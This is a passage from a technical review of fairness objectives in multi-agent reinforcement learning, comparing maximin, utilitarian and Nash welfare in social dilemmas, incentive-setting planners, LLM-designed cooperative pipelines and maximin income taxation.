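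The optimum in Escape Room is good only if returns are summed. In the five-agent room, three agents get 10 each and the two at the lever get almost nothing after payment. A maximin planner that counts returns before payments would score this below doing nothing, since the lever-pullers get −1 and would get 0 if everyone stayed put. If the agents take turns at the lever, however, each can expect 28/5 = 5.6 per episode, which is the best possible minimum. MetaGrad's payments in this test cannot bring about such turn-taking, because the payment for a given action is the same whichever agent takes it. Besides replacing the sum with the minimum, the planner would therefore need a payment rule that can treat agents differently and keep track of whose turn it is.

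A second test, Cleanup, has a similar division of labour, because cleaning is necessary but earns no reward by itself. On a small map with two agents, MetaGrad rewarded one for cleaning while the other collected apples, and their total return came close to that of a single controller directing both.

A planner that looks ahead by only one update can miss the later harm its choices cause when agents respond slowly. In one run of a simulated economy, where the planner set taxes to maximise productivity times equality, MetaGrad quickly found taxes that made incomes nearly equal. Measured welfare peaked at about episode 1,300, but by about episode 8,900 the agents had cut back their work and productivity had fallen to its lowest point. The planner later adjusted its taxes and productivity recovered.

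### Changing the game instead of predicting the learner

A planner can avoid predicting the agents' updates by making the action that is best for the group also the best for each agent. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure) does this using records of past play. For each agent and situation, the planner estimates which action would most raise the total reward, which would most raise the agent's own reward without payments, and which would do so with payments, holding the other agents' actions fixed. If the agent's best action with payments differs from the group's, the planner changes the payments until the two match. It also tries to avoid paying where the agent's best action without payments already matches the group's.

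This method doesn't need to know the agents' policies or how they learn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, it changed the payoffs until both greed and fear were negative, which removes the dilemma. In Escape Room, it reached 28 in the smaller version and 45 in the larger one. These are the same optimal outcomes as MetaGrad's 26 and 40, but the numbers are higher because Guresti and colleagues report totals before subtracting payments. With their own implementation of MetaGrad, they reproduced its success in the smaller room but not in the larger one.

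In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched the total reward that agents achieve when they share all rewards, but its results became erratic late in training, as the agents' behaviour moved away from what the planner had learned about. Guresti and colleagues stabilised it by making the agents start learning from scratch every 1,000 episodes. Such resets are acceptable in training but don't help a planner that must steer agents already in use. The payment rule worked better once it was finished and frozen, and new agents learned much faster under it than with shared rewards. Sharing rewards can therefore slow learning even when it removes the conflict, probably because each agent's reward then also reflects what the other agent did.

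IQ-Flow is harder to adapt to maximin than the look-ahead rule. It estimates the value of actions to the group by adding up rewards over time, but the lowest total reward among the agents generally isn't the sum of the lowest rewards at each step. One adaptation could replace the group's total with a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, raising the weight on whoever is behind. But the weights might swing back and forth between agents without settling on a fair policy. The look-ahead rule also uses weights, but only to find the next small update.

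### Choosing who leads

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use a mediator to choose which agent leads, with maximin as its goal from the start. The mediator rewards an agent for acting fairly by letting it lead again, so the method works only if leading is an advantage.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. If one selfish agent leads for all four steps of an episode, the other ends up with −8. If two selfish agents take turns leading, each gets 2, and if they take turns and cooperate, each gets 6. The mediator therefore has to give leaders a reason to cooperate as well as alternate them.

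The mediator does this in three stages:

1. It estimates every agent's future return under each possible leader and chooses the leader that gives the highest minimum.
2. It adds the rewards each agent has already received, so that a leader's past behaviour affects its chance of leading again.
3. At the end of the episode, it can transfer rewards between agents, because a leader in the last step has no future turn to lose.

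The third stage is a payment, but the mediator can leave it as a threat. If the last leader acts fairly, it transfers nothing.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi compared the full method with versions that lacked the later stages, and with fixed leaders, alternating leaders and leaders chosen by vote. They ran the matrix games for 200,000 episodes, five times each, with two and four agents. In their version of Chicken, a selfish leader gets 7 and its follower 2, while each agent gets 6 if they all brake. The full method reached the best possible minimum in this game. With two agents, that is 24 each over four steps, compared with 18 each when selfish agents take turns leading. The method also came close to the best minimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leaders could still defect in the last step without the end-of-episode transfer. When the record of past rewards was removed, they switched between fair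 and unfair actions.

Results were similar in a resource-collection game, where a leader could choose a resource that gave it 5 and its follower 1, or one that gave each of them 4. When every leader had a selfish option, only the full method consistently got them to choose the fair one.

These games leave out much of the usual difficulty. Followers in the Prisoner's Dilemma automatically copy the leader, so no agent can defect against a cooperator, and the mediator only has to influence one agent at a time. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents converge to a fair outcome if everyone knows how the environment works, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has exactly one best way to improve its chances of leading again. The method suits settings with a real leadership position, such as a rotating council president, but these results provide little evidence about agents that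 act simultaneously.

### Offering a share

A planner may also have an interest of its own. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies a planner that offers all agents the same contract, under which each agent keeps a share α_t of what it produces at step t and the planner takes the rest. (This α_t is unrelated to the α of alpha-fair welfare.) Agents differ in skill, which the planner cannot see. Working costs each agent a fixed amount, and agents can reject the contract.

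For any given set of actions, the share affects only who gets the output. It can change total output only by changing whether the agents accept and how they work. Because everyone gets the same share at any one step, the planner cannot directly transfer income from the more skilled agent to the less skilled one.

The planner maximises its own income minus λ times the variance of wealth across all parties, itself included. Without the income term, it would favour a contract that nobody accepts, because everyone would then have the same wealth, namely nothing. A maximin planner would not have this problem, since it prefers any outcome in which everybody has a positive return.

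Tłuczek and colleagues tested this planner with two agents in a milder version of the Coin Game. An agent's reward is its skill multiplied by 1 for a coin of its own colour, or by 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. They report the wealth of the poorest party as a "Rawlsian" score, although no planner in the experiment maximises it. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Planner | Total wealth | Poorest party |
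|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own income | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Always offers two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Also values what the agents produce (λ = 12) | 43.0 | 6.9 |
| Also penalises variance (λ = 1) | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| No planner (agents only) | 44.6 | 18.0 |

The selfish planner offered so little that the system collapsed. Among the planners that took a share, the one that penalised variance did best for the poorest party. Its score of 14.7 is close to the 15.2 that each of the three parties would get from an equal split of 45.5. But the poorer agent had 18.0 with no planner, and must have had less under the variance penalty, because the planner counted itself as a party and took about a third of the wealth. Before calling such a scheme Rawlsian, one has to decide whether the planner's own return should count.

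The second test was a larger economy in which agents gather resources, trade them and build houses. A weak penalty on variance (λ = 0.1) gave the best result. Total wealth was 306 and the poorest party had 75.5, compared with 171 and 63.0 without a planner. Raising λ to 1 reduced the variance by about three quarters, but total wealth fell to 152 and the poorest party's wealth to 33.1. The poorest party therefore did best when variance was the largest in the test, mainly because total wealth was so much higher. The Gini index, which measures inequality relative to total wealth, differed little between the two settings of λ. The exact figures are uncertain because the runs varied a lot and Tłuczek and colleagues found good values of λ by trying several. Even so, a planner meant to help the worst-off should have their return directly in its objective, because a planner can reduce variance by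 making everyone poorer.

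## What a maximin goal does to cooperation

Mutual cooperation maximises both the maximin and the utilitarian objective in every symmetric two-player social dilemma. If both agents cooperate, their returns add up to 2R, which is more than the total when one exploits the other (T + S) or when both defect (2P). The smaller return is R if both cooperate, at most S if one exploits the other, and P if both defect, and R exceeds both S and P by definition. Randomising over these outcomes can't raise the smaller expected return above R, because the expected total is at most 2R and the worse-off agent gets at most half of it. Because mutual cooperation splits the largest possible total equally, it also maximises Nash welfare, alpha-fair welfare and the generalised Gini function, provided that returns are positive where the function requires it.

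The functions rank the remaining outcomes differently, which affects how easily agents start to cooperate and how easily they keep it up.

### Starting and sustaining cooperation

If each agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 adopts the planner's goal as its own, both agents get the same score.

| Outcome | Score if the goal is the sum | Score if the goal is the minimum |
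|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 |
| One cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose goal is the sum of both payoffs always raises its score by cooperating. If the goal is the minimum payoff instead, cooperating raises the score when the other agent cooperates but lowers it when the other defects, because a lone cooperator gets less than it would under mutual defection. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. In Chicken, a lone cooperator gets more than it would under mutual defection, so cooperating always raises the score. For example, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0, the minimum is 3 if both agents cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does.

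Agents may also care about each other only partly. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, work out how much concern is enough. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus a times the logarithm of the other's, where a runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully altruistic one. At a = 1 both agents maximise Nash welfare, which engineers call proportional fairness. Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

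(1 + a) log R ≥ log T + a log S,

so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once a reaches

(log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so we add 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. The threshold is then 0.16. The same method gives thresholds for other welfare functions, and also the value of a above which mutual defection stops being an equilibrium.

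| What each agent weighs | a needed to sustain mutual cooperation | a needed to break up mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Logarithms of payoffs (Nash) | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Alpha-fair values, α = 2 | 0.07 | 1.67 |

As α grows, the first threshold approaches 0 and the second grows without limit. The more a function favours the poorer agent, the more weight it gives to an exploited cooperator's loss, so agents need less altruism to avoid exploiting one. But they need more altruism to leave mutual defection, because whoever cooperates first is exploited. At α = 2, even fully altruistic agents can remain in mutual defection.

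These thresholds assume that agents apply the function to actual payoffs. If they apply it to expected returns, as Xu and colleagues do when they extend the method to longer games, an agent can also choose to defect only occasionally. Near an outcome where both agents have the same return, every function with a finite α gives the two agents equal weight. A slight increase in defection gains the agent 1 for every 3 its partner loses, so all the thresholds in the table become one third. An agent with a = 0.2 would then defect occasionally, although it should cooperate according to the formula for logarithms.

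### When exploitation pays

The planners choose different outcomes once T + S exceeds 2R, which violates one of the conditions for a social dilemma. If T rises to 7 in the original game while R stays at 3 and S at 0, exploitation yields a total of 7 per round and mutual cooperation only 6. A utilitarian planner then prefers exploitation, even if the same agent is the victim every time. That agent gets 0 per round, less than the 1 it would get if both agents defected.

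A maximin planner that looks at long-run returns makes the agents take turns exploiting each other, so that each averages 3.5 per step. The total is still 7, so sharing it equally doesn't reduce it. If the planner instead took the minimum at each step, it would score turn-taking as 0 and choose steady cooperation. Discounting slightly favours the agent that exploits first. With γ = 0.9, the two agents get 36.8 and 33.2, compared with 30 each from steady cooperation. If γ is below 0.75, the agent that goes second would prefer steady cooperation, unless a coin toss decides who goes first.

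Cleanup has a similar structure, because some agents have to clean the river while others collect the apples. The planner can assign the cleaning to the same agents permanently or rotate it.

### Designing for the sum and for the minimum

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, compared the two goals using two language models. The first, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a program that controls the agents and revises it based on the results. The second, Claude Opus 4.6, is a coding agent that redesigns this process. It can change the first model's instructions, feedback, helper functions and number of revisions. After each redesign, Gallego's system scores the resulting program on new random starts, by either the total reward or the smallest return. The coding agent keeps the redesign if the score beats the previous best and otherwise undoes it.

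In this version of Cleanup, ten agents play for 1,000 steps. An agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 1 from the shooter and 50 from the target. Gallego ran each combination of model and goal twice in Cleanup. In Gathering, four agents collect apples that regrow on a fixed timer, and they can temporarily remove rivals from the game. There the coding agent optimized only the sum of the four agents' returns, because this already made the returns nearly equal.

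The table gives averages over runs. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, and it can fall below 0 when some returns are negative.

| Game and program writer | Goal | Total reward per step | Equality | Smallest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | before redesign | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | sum | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet | before redesign | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
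| Cleanup, Sonnet | sum | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Cleanup, Sonnet | minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini | before redesign | 2.04 | 0.90 | 412 |
| Gathering, Gemini | sum | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Sonnet | before redesign | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Gathering, Sonnet | sum | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

In Cleanup, optimising the sum left the worst-off agent worse off than before the redesign. With Gemini, the average return per episode was about 320, but the worst-off agent lost 211. Under the maximin goal, the average was about 316 and the worst-off agent had 290. Compared with optimising the sum, the maximin goal lowered the group's total by about 40 units, or 1%, and raised the smallest return by about 500.

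With Sonnet, maximin reduced the total by 18%. This figure is uncertain because it averages two quite different runs, one with a total of 2.93 per step (a loss of about 6%) and one with 2.21 (about 29%). Gallego attributes the larger loss to Sonnet's difficulty in programming complex coordination. If so, that loss came mostly from the difficulty of finding a fair policy rather than from fairness itself, since Gemini found a fair policy that lost almost nothing.

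The difference in the smallest return came from how the programs divided the cleaning. When the goal was the sum, the coding agent steered the program writer towards permanent roles, so some agents always cleaned and paid for it. In three of the four maximin runs, it suggested a rota instead. An agent cleans when

(agent number + shift number) mod 10

is below the number of cleaners needed, where each shift lasts about 50 steps. With three cleaners at a time, every agent spends 300 of the 1,000 steps cleaning. In the fourth maximin run, all the agents switched between cleaning and collecting together, depending on how dirty the river was. None of the four runs that optimised the sum produced any explicit fairness mechanism.

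The coding agent's instructions did not include a rota and were the same for both goals, apart from the name of the score to maximise. Gallego infers that the agent worked out the connection between rotation and maximin from the scores. The connection could also have come from the language model's training data, which includes plenty of text about sharing chores. Either way, the goal determined whether the agent used rotation.

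Changing only the program writer's instructions worked much less well. Gallego tested this with GEPA, a method for improving prompts automatically, using a similar number of evaluations. When the goal was to maximize the smallest return, that return averaged 143 with Gemini and −147 with Sonnet. In one Sonnet run, all the agents cleaned and none ate, which gave perfect equality and a total of −2.87 per step.

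Gallego also had a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, write the programs. In Cleanup, optimising the minimum produced a total of 1.71 per step, while optimising the sum produced only 0.87. Gallego suggests that fairness goals may help weaker models because they push the design towards structured coordination. However, since the maximin policy had the higher total, the search for the largest sum must have missed a better policy. With only one run for each goal, we can't tell whether this happens regularly.

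In Gathering, when the goal was to maximize the sum of returns, the worst-off agent already received more than 90% of the average, so maximin could have raised that agent's return only slightly without increasing the total. Gallego concludes that fairness needs a designed mechanism when some agents must make a sacrifice for everyone, but arises without one when all agents need to show the same restraint. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two games, and the agents in Gathering were alike.

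The main limit of the experiment is that one program controlled all the agents, so no agent could skip its shift to collect apples, although each would have gained by doing so. Like the linear programme for smaller problems, the results show what a maximin planner should aim for and how little it might have to give up, but not whether self-interested learners would accept the rota.

### Agents that carry the goal themselves

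A designer who builds the agents can instead write concern for the worst-off into each agent's reward. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) did this in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, with agents they call RAWL·E. Four agents live on a grid where berries grow, and they can eat the berries, carry them or throw them to each other. In one scenario, tall agents can reach only berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the other, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

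Woodgate and colleagues define an agent's well-being as the number of days it could still survive, given its health and the berries it carries. A RAWL·E agent gives itself a bonus of 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group. It gives itself a penalty of 0.4 if it could have done so but chose another action. They compared groups of these agents with groups of ordinary learners over 2,000 test episodes. Both kinds of agent earned 0.5 for throwing a berry, and Woodgate and colleagues lowered RAWL·E's rewards for finding and eating berries to offset the extra bonus. The results for the allotments were:

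| Measure | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The lowest well-being rose by half and total well-being by 16%. The differences in the fewest berries eaten and the total eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was negligible. RAWL·E agents more often learned to throw berries when they were healthy, had some to spare and had a neighbour in trouble. The effects were smaller in the scenario with tall and short agents.

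Agents can receive the bonus at each step, but it doesn't penalise taking turns as a sum of per-step minimums would, because well-being carries over from earlier steps. Its fixed size is a weakness because an agent can earn more by raising the minimum in several small steps than in one large one. The experiments also didn't include agents that got a bonus for raising the group's total, so the improvement might come from any added concern for others rather than specifically from concern for the worst-off.

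Xu and colleagues' experiment compares the sum of returns with Nash welfare, but doesn't test maximin. They trained seven agents in Cleanup, each with its own neural network, for episodes of 100 steps. When every agent maximised the sum of the returns, the group collected about 40 apples per episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini index was near 0.8. When every agent maximised Nash welfare, as the sum of the logarithms of the returns, the group collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly.

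The agents trained on the sum collected fewer apples because they failed to learn what their goal required, not because the goal favors a smaller total. A utilitarian planner would also choose 120 apples over 40. Xu and colleagues explain that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples gets a signal that often has nothing to do with its own actions. Taking logarithms reduces this problem by giving less weight to the returns of successful agents, and partial altruism reduced it further. Among the logarithmic versions, an altruism level of a = 0.7 gave the best total, while full altruism did worst on both total apples and equality. At a = 0.2, the agents gave too little weight to each other's returns to coordinate the cleaning.

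Xu and colleagues note that they have no proof that the method converges, and that better utilitarian algorithms exist. Their seven agents also put little pressure on the supply of apples. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, where a single program coordinated everyone, optimising the sum gave a slightly larger total than optimising the minimum. A fair goal may therefore help separate learners by making learning easier, which better training methods could also do.

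Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes how agents learn from them. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025), each agent computes two gradients, one for its own return and one for the group's average. If the gradients conflict, the agent follows the one for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. An agent therefore works to raise its own return when it is below the average and the group's average when it is above, without lowering the other in either case.

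Kim and Sycara tested this in a version of the Coin Game in which 15 of every 16 coins are green. The total is highest when each agent takes only its own colour, which gives the green agent 15 and the red agent 1. Each green coin that the red agent takes raises its return by 1 but lowers the green agent's by 3, because the green agent loses the coin and receives a penalty of 2. Their returns become equal, at 4.5 each, when the red agent takes an average of 3.5 of the 15 green coins. Maximin therefore reduces the total from 16 to 9, or by 44%. Dividing the cleaning in Cleanup reduces the total much less because any agent can do the work equally well, whereas here the worse-off agent can be helped only by harming the other.

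Kim and Sycara's method gave both agents nearly identical returns and a higher minimum return than any of the six alternatives tested. The Gini index was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for agents trained on the group's average return. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, the index fell from 0.56 to 0.22 while the average return stayed about the same. These results come from four random seeds. Kim and Sycara prove that neither agent's return falls after a small enough step and that the gap between the two returns disappears, but the second proof assumes that conflicts keep recurring. The guarantee also treats each agent's step separately, while in practice the other agents are learning too.

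### When the agents differ

The proof that both planners want mutual cooperation relied on symmetry. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to whatever sentence that prisoner receives. Each payoff is minus the number of years in prison.

| First prisoner, second prisoner | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum |
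|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (−1, −6) | −7 | −6 |
| First cooperates, second defects | (−3, −5) | −8 | −5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | (0, −8) | −8 | −8 |
| Both defect | (−2, −7) | −9 | −7 |

A utilitarian planner still wants mutual cooperation, but a maximin planner wants the second prisoner to exploit the first. The second prisoner is always worse off, and exploiting the first shortens their sentence by a year. A utilitarian planner can also want exploitation if one agent's stakes are large enough. If the first prisoner's payoffs were ten times as large, it would want the first to exploit the second, because the total would be −8, compared with −16 for mutual cooperation.

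Demir and colleagues tested two existing methods that reward agents for having returns similar to everyone else's. In the first, inequity aversion, an agent loses reward for being either behind or ahead of others. The second gives each agent a target ratio of its own reward to the average reward of the others. Ten agents played Harvest, where half got 0.5 for each apple and half got 1.5, so agents that behaved identically got very different returns.

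Both methods had unintended effects. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under the second method, the low-reward agents attacked the high-reward ones with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, because this narrowed the gap. A maximin goal would not reward such attacks unless they raised the lowest return. This is an important advantage over goals based directly on inequality, although maximin can also reward defection by a disadvantaged agent, as in the prisoner example.

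Demir and colleagues propose three changes:

- Each agent's recent reward is rescaled to run from 0 at the lowest level it has had in the episode to 1 at the highest, before any comparison with others.
- The designer can make agents with more influence over the environment care more about fairness.
- Agents estimate how others are doing from those they can see, who also pass on what they know about the rest.

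In Harvest with unequal rewards, agents trained with the revised methods no longer showed signs of targeted attacks and made better use of the apples over time. In the Coin Game, agents with unequal rewards learned sooner and more reliably to take only their own coins. The revised methods also helped when agents got equal rewards but their actions had different effects, for example when some had a wider beam in Harvest.

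Rescaling also solves the prisoner example. Both prisoners score 0.67 under mutual cooperation, and the lower score is 0 if either exploits the other, so even a maximin planner prefers cooperation. But this works only because rescaling ignores the five extra years, along with every other lasting difference between the agents. It also scores each agent relative to what that agent has had before. Suppose one agent has never had more than 1 and now has 1, while another started from 0, once had 10 and now has 5. The first scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the method treats the poorer agent as better off. A designer who wants to know whether agents are cooperating may accept this, but it makes the method unsuitable for a planner meant to help the worst-off.

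### Agents trained for different welfare functions

So far, all the agents in a game have shared a designer, or at least an idea of fairness. In practice, two companies might train agents separately, one to maximise the sum and the other to protect the worst-off. In the concert game, an agent trained for the sum goes to Bach and one trained for maximin goes to Stravinsky, so both get nothing, although going to either concert together would have been better for both.

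Stastny and colleagues tested how well separately trained agents cooperate. Their main algorithm is a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes its partner when the partner appears to defect. Some agents used the sum of the agents' rewards as the welfare function. Others used an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two agents' recent rewards. None used the minimum, so the results apply to maximin only by analogy.

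The agents played two ordinary dilemmas and two bargaining games in which the best outcome depends on the welfare function. The bargaining games were a repeated version of the concert game and a variant of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. The agents must collect one of the coins together, and it benefits one agent more than the other. The second coin belongs to a single agent, which can collect it alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total payoff, but an inequity-averse agent wants whichever agent gains less from them to collect some of its own coins too.

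In the ordinary dilemmas, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, their performance fell slightly when they had been trained for the same welfare function and sharply when they had been trained for different ones. Agents can also disagree when they are trained without an explicit welfare function. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with another algorithm, which accounts for how the partner learns but includes no explicit measure of fairness. In the concert game, different pairs settled on different concerts, and agents from different pairs then failed to coordinate.

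To fix this, Stastny and colleagues give an agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following another function in the set, the agent picks again at random from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of these functions. They call this policy norm-adaptive. The next table shows the results in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 is complete failure, and 1 is the best possible result under whichever of the two functions rates the outcome higher.

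| First agent's functions | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The agents failed almost completely, scoring 0.12, when the first was trained for the sum and the second was inequity-averse. The reverse pairing scored 0.92. Making the second agent adaptive raised the failing pair's score to 0.69, and making the first adaptive raised it to 0.91. The order probably matters because one agent gains more from the shared coins than the other. If that agent is inequity-averse and its partner is trained for the sum, both have reason to keep collecting shared coins. In the failing pair, the agent that gains less probably took its own coins to even out the rewards, and its partner probably punished it for defecting. Stastny and colleagues did observe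 agents punishing behaviour that was meant to be fair.

Adaptive agents need at least one welfare function in common, and in the concert game they failed to coordinate only when they had none. Flexible agents are also easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts either function ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. A stubborn first agent gets 4 against a flexible partner, and a stubborn second agent gets 2. If both are flexible and equally likely to settle on either concert, they average 3 and 1.5. If both are stubborn, they get nothing. This makes the choice between stubborn and flexible a game of Chicken, in which each developer has a reason to make its agent stubborn if it expects the other agent to be flexible.

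A cleverer policy cannot fully remove this problem. Suppose two agents each play their part of a different equilibrium, chosen using different welfare functions. Neither agent can get a higher payoff than it would by switching to its partner's equilibrium, since otherwise it would have a reason to deviate from that equilibrium. In the concert game, this limits the first agent's payoff to 2 and the second's to 1. Stastny and colleagues conclude that an agent can cooperate more successfully with partners who hold other norms only by becoming open to exploitation.

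The developers could avoid the conflict by agreeing on a welfare function before they deploy their agents. In the concert game, the choice between the sum and maximin changes the total by 1, while failing to agree lowers it by at least 4. But the experiments assume that each agent has access to the other's rewards, and developers may have reasons to misreport them. The second agent in the concert game prefers Stravinsky whether its goal is maximin or only its own reward, so its partner cannot infer the goal from its choices.

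## Maximin taxation: when redistribution changes behaviour

Income tax is the oldest worked-out case of a planner with a chosen welfare function and agents who respond to its incentives. The economist James Mirrlees introduced the modern version in 1971. In his model, the government sees what people earn, but not how able they are or how hard they work, so it can tax only their income. It would share all income equally if redistribution didn't change behaviour, but people who keep less of what they earn may choose to earn less.

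### The best flat tax

Suppose everyone pays the same share t of their earnings, and the government divides the revenue equally, so that each person gets the same grant. A person who would earn z_0 without the tax earns

z = z_0 (1 − t)^e.

The exponent e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly earnings respond to the share people keep. At e = 0.5, for example, a 75% tax halves earnings.

Let the poorest person be unable to work and live entirely on the grant. The planner counts the grant as part of each person's return, so maximin means making the grant as large as possible, and therefore raising the most revenue. Revenue per person is proportional to t(1 − t)^e. Setting its derivative to zero gives

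(1 − t)^e − e t (1 − t)^(e−1) = 0, so 1 − t = e t, and t = 1/(1 + e).

The maximin rate is 80% at e = 0.25, 67% at e = 0.5 and 50% at e = 1.

A planner that maximises the plain sum of incomes, minus the cost of effort, sets the tax rate t to zero. All the revenue goes back to the taxpayers, so it cancels out of the sum and leaves total earnings minus the cost of effort. People work until the effort of earning one more unit outweighs the 1 − t they keep. That unit would add 1 to the group's total income, so the group loses the difference, t, when the tax discourages someone from earning it.

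The table applies this to three people who would earn 0, 60 and 120 without a tax, with e = 0.5. Returns are incomes after tax and grant, minus the cost of effort.

| Tax rate | Grant | Returns | Sum | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | (0, 40, 80) | 120 | sum |
| 41% | 18.9 | (18.9, 37.0, 55.2) | 111.1 | Nash |
| 67% | 23.1 | (23.1, 30.8, 38.5) | 92.4 | maximin |
| 90% | 17.1 | (17.1, 18.3, 19.6) | 55.0 | none |

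Moving from the Nash rate to the maximin rate gives the poorest person 4.2 more but lowers the group's total by 18.7. Tax rates above 67% make everyone worse off, including the poorest.

The maximin rate is lower if the poorest person works, because that person then pays the tax too. If they earn a fraction m of average earnings, the maximin rate is (1 − m)/(1 − m + e). With e = 0.5, the rate drops from 67% when m = 0 to 50% when m = 0.5.

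### The top rate

Real income taxes have brackets. In 2001, the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal rate at each income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a e).

G is the value the planner places on an extra unit of income for people above z, relative to its value for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are distributed around and above z.

For the top bracket, the reasoning is short. Suppose the bracket starts at z* and the people in it earn m* on average. Raising the rate by one point collects 1% of m* − z* from each of them if they don't respond. But they now keep a smaller share, so their earnings fall by e/(1 − τ) per cent, and the government loses τ times that fall. The gain and the loss balance when

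m* − z* = e m* τ/(1 − τ).

If we write a for m*/(m* − z*), we get τ = 1/(1 + a e), which is Saez's formula with G = 0. If the bracket starts at zero, a is 1 and the formula reduces to the flat-tax result. In 2011, Saez and Peter Diamond used a = 1.5 and e = 0.25 for the United States, which gives a top rate of 73%. With e = 0.5, the rate would be 57%.

A planner who maximises the sum of utilities would set nearly the same rate for the very rich if an extra dollar adds almost nothing to their utility, because G is then close to zero for them too. This planner differs more from a maximin planner over people on modest incomes. If the poorest person earns nothing, a maximin planner sets G at zero for everybody who earns anything, so it maximises revenue from low earners as well. At low incomes, a is usually small, because most people earn more. With a = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the marginal rate is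 89%. Someone just above the bottom would keep 11 cents of each extra dollar, and a maximin planner would give no weight to that person's loss.

The formula assumes that each person's earnings depend only on their own tax rate, that the planner knows the elasticity, and that people don't move income from one year to another.

### Learning the schedule instead

A planner can avoid these assumptions by learning from how simulated agents respond. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained a neural network to set taxes this way. They reported a revised version with more settings in *The AI Economist* (2021).

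In the revised version, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as moving. An agent's return rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its effort. Agents with little building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build.

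An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it shares out the revenue equally. It sees the agents' incomes, possessions and trades, but not their skills.

The agents and the planner learn at the same time by trial and error, which is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Agents can learn to do nothing if taxes or the penalty for effort are high early in training. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the agents without taxes first and phase in the penalty for effort. They then introduce taxes, with a cap on rates that rises from 10% to 100%. At first the planner chooses rates almost at random, so the agents learn what to do under many tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise.

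Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed in Escape Room but works for this planner, probably because of the random taxes. The agents observe the current rates and have already learned how to respond to them, so a new schedule can change their behaviour within the same episode rather than only after further learning.

### What the planner maximised

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two objectives. They call the first utilitarian, but it is an average of the agents' utilities weighted by the inverse of each agent's income. Because the weights change with income, this measure can fall when one agent gains and nobody loses, which violates the Pareto principle. Leaving effort aside, two agents with 100 and 1,000 coins score 63.7. If the second agent's coins rise to 10,000, the score drops to 58.7, because that agent's weight shrinks from 1/11 to 1/101.

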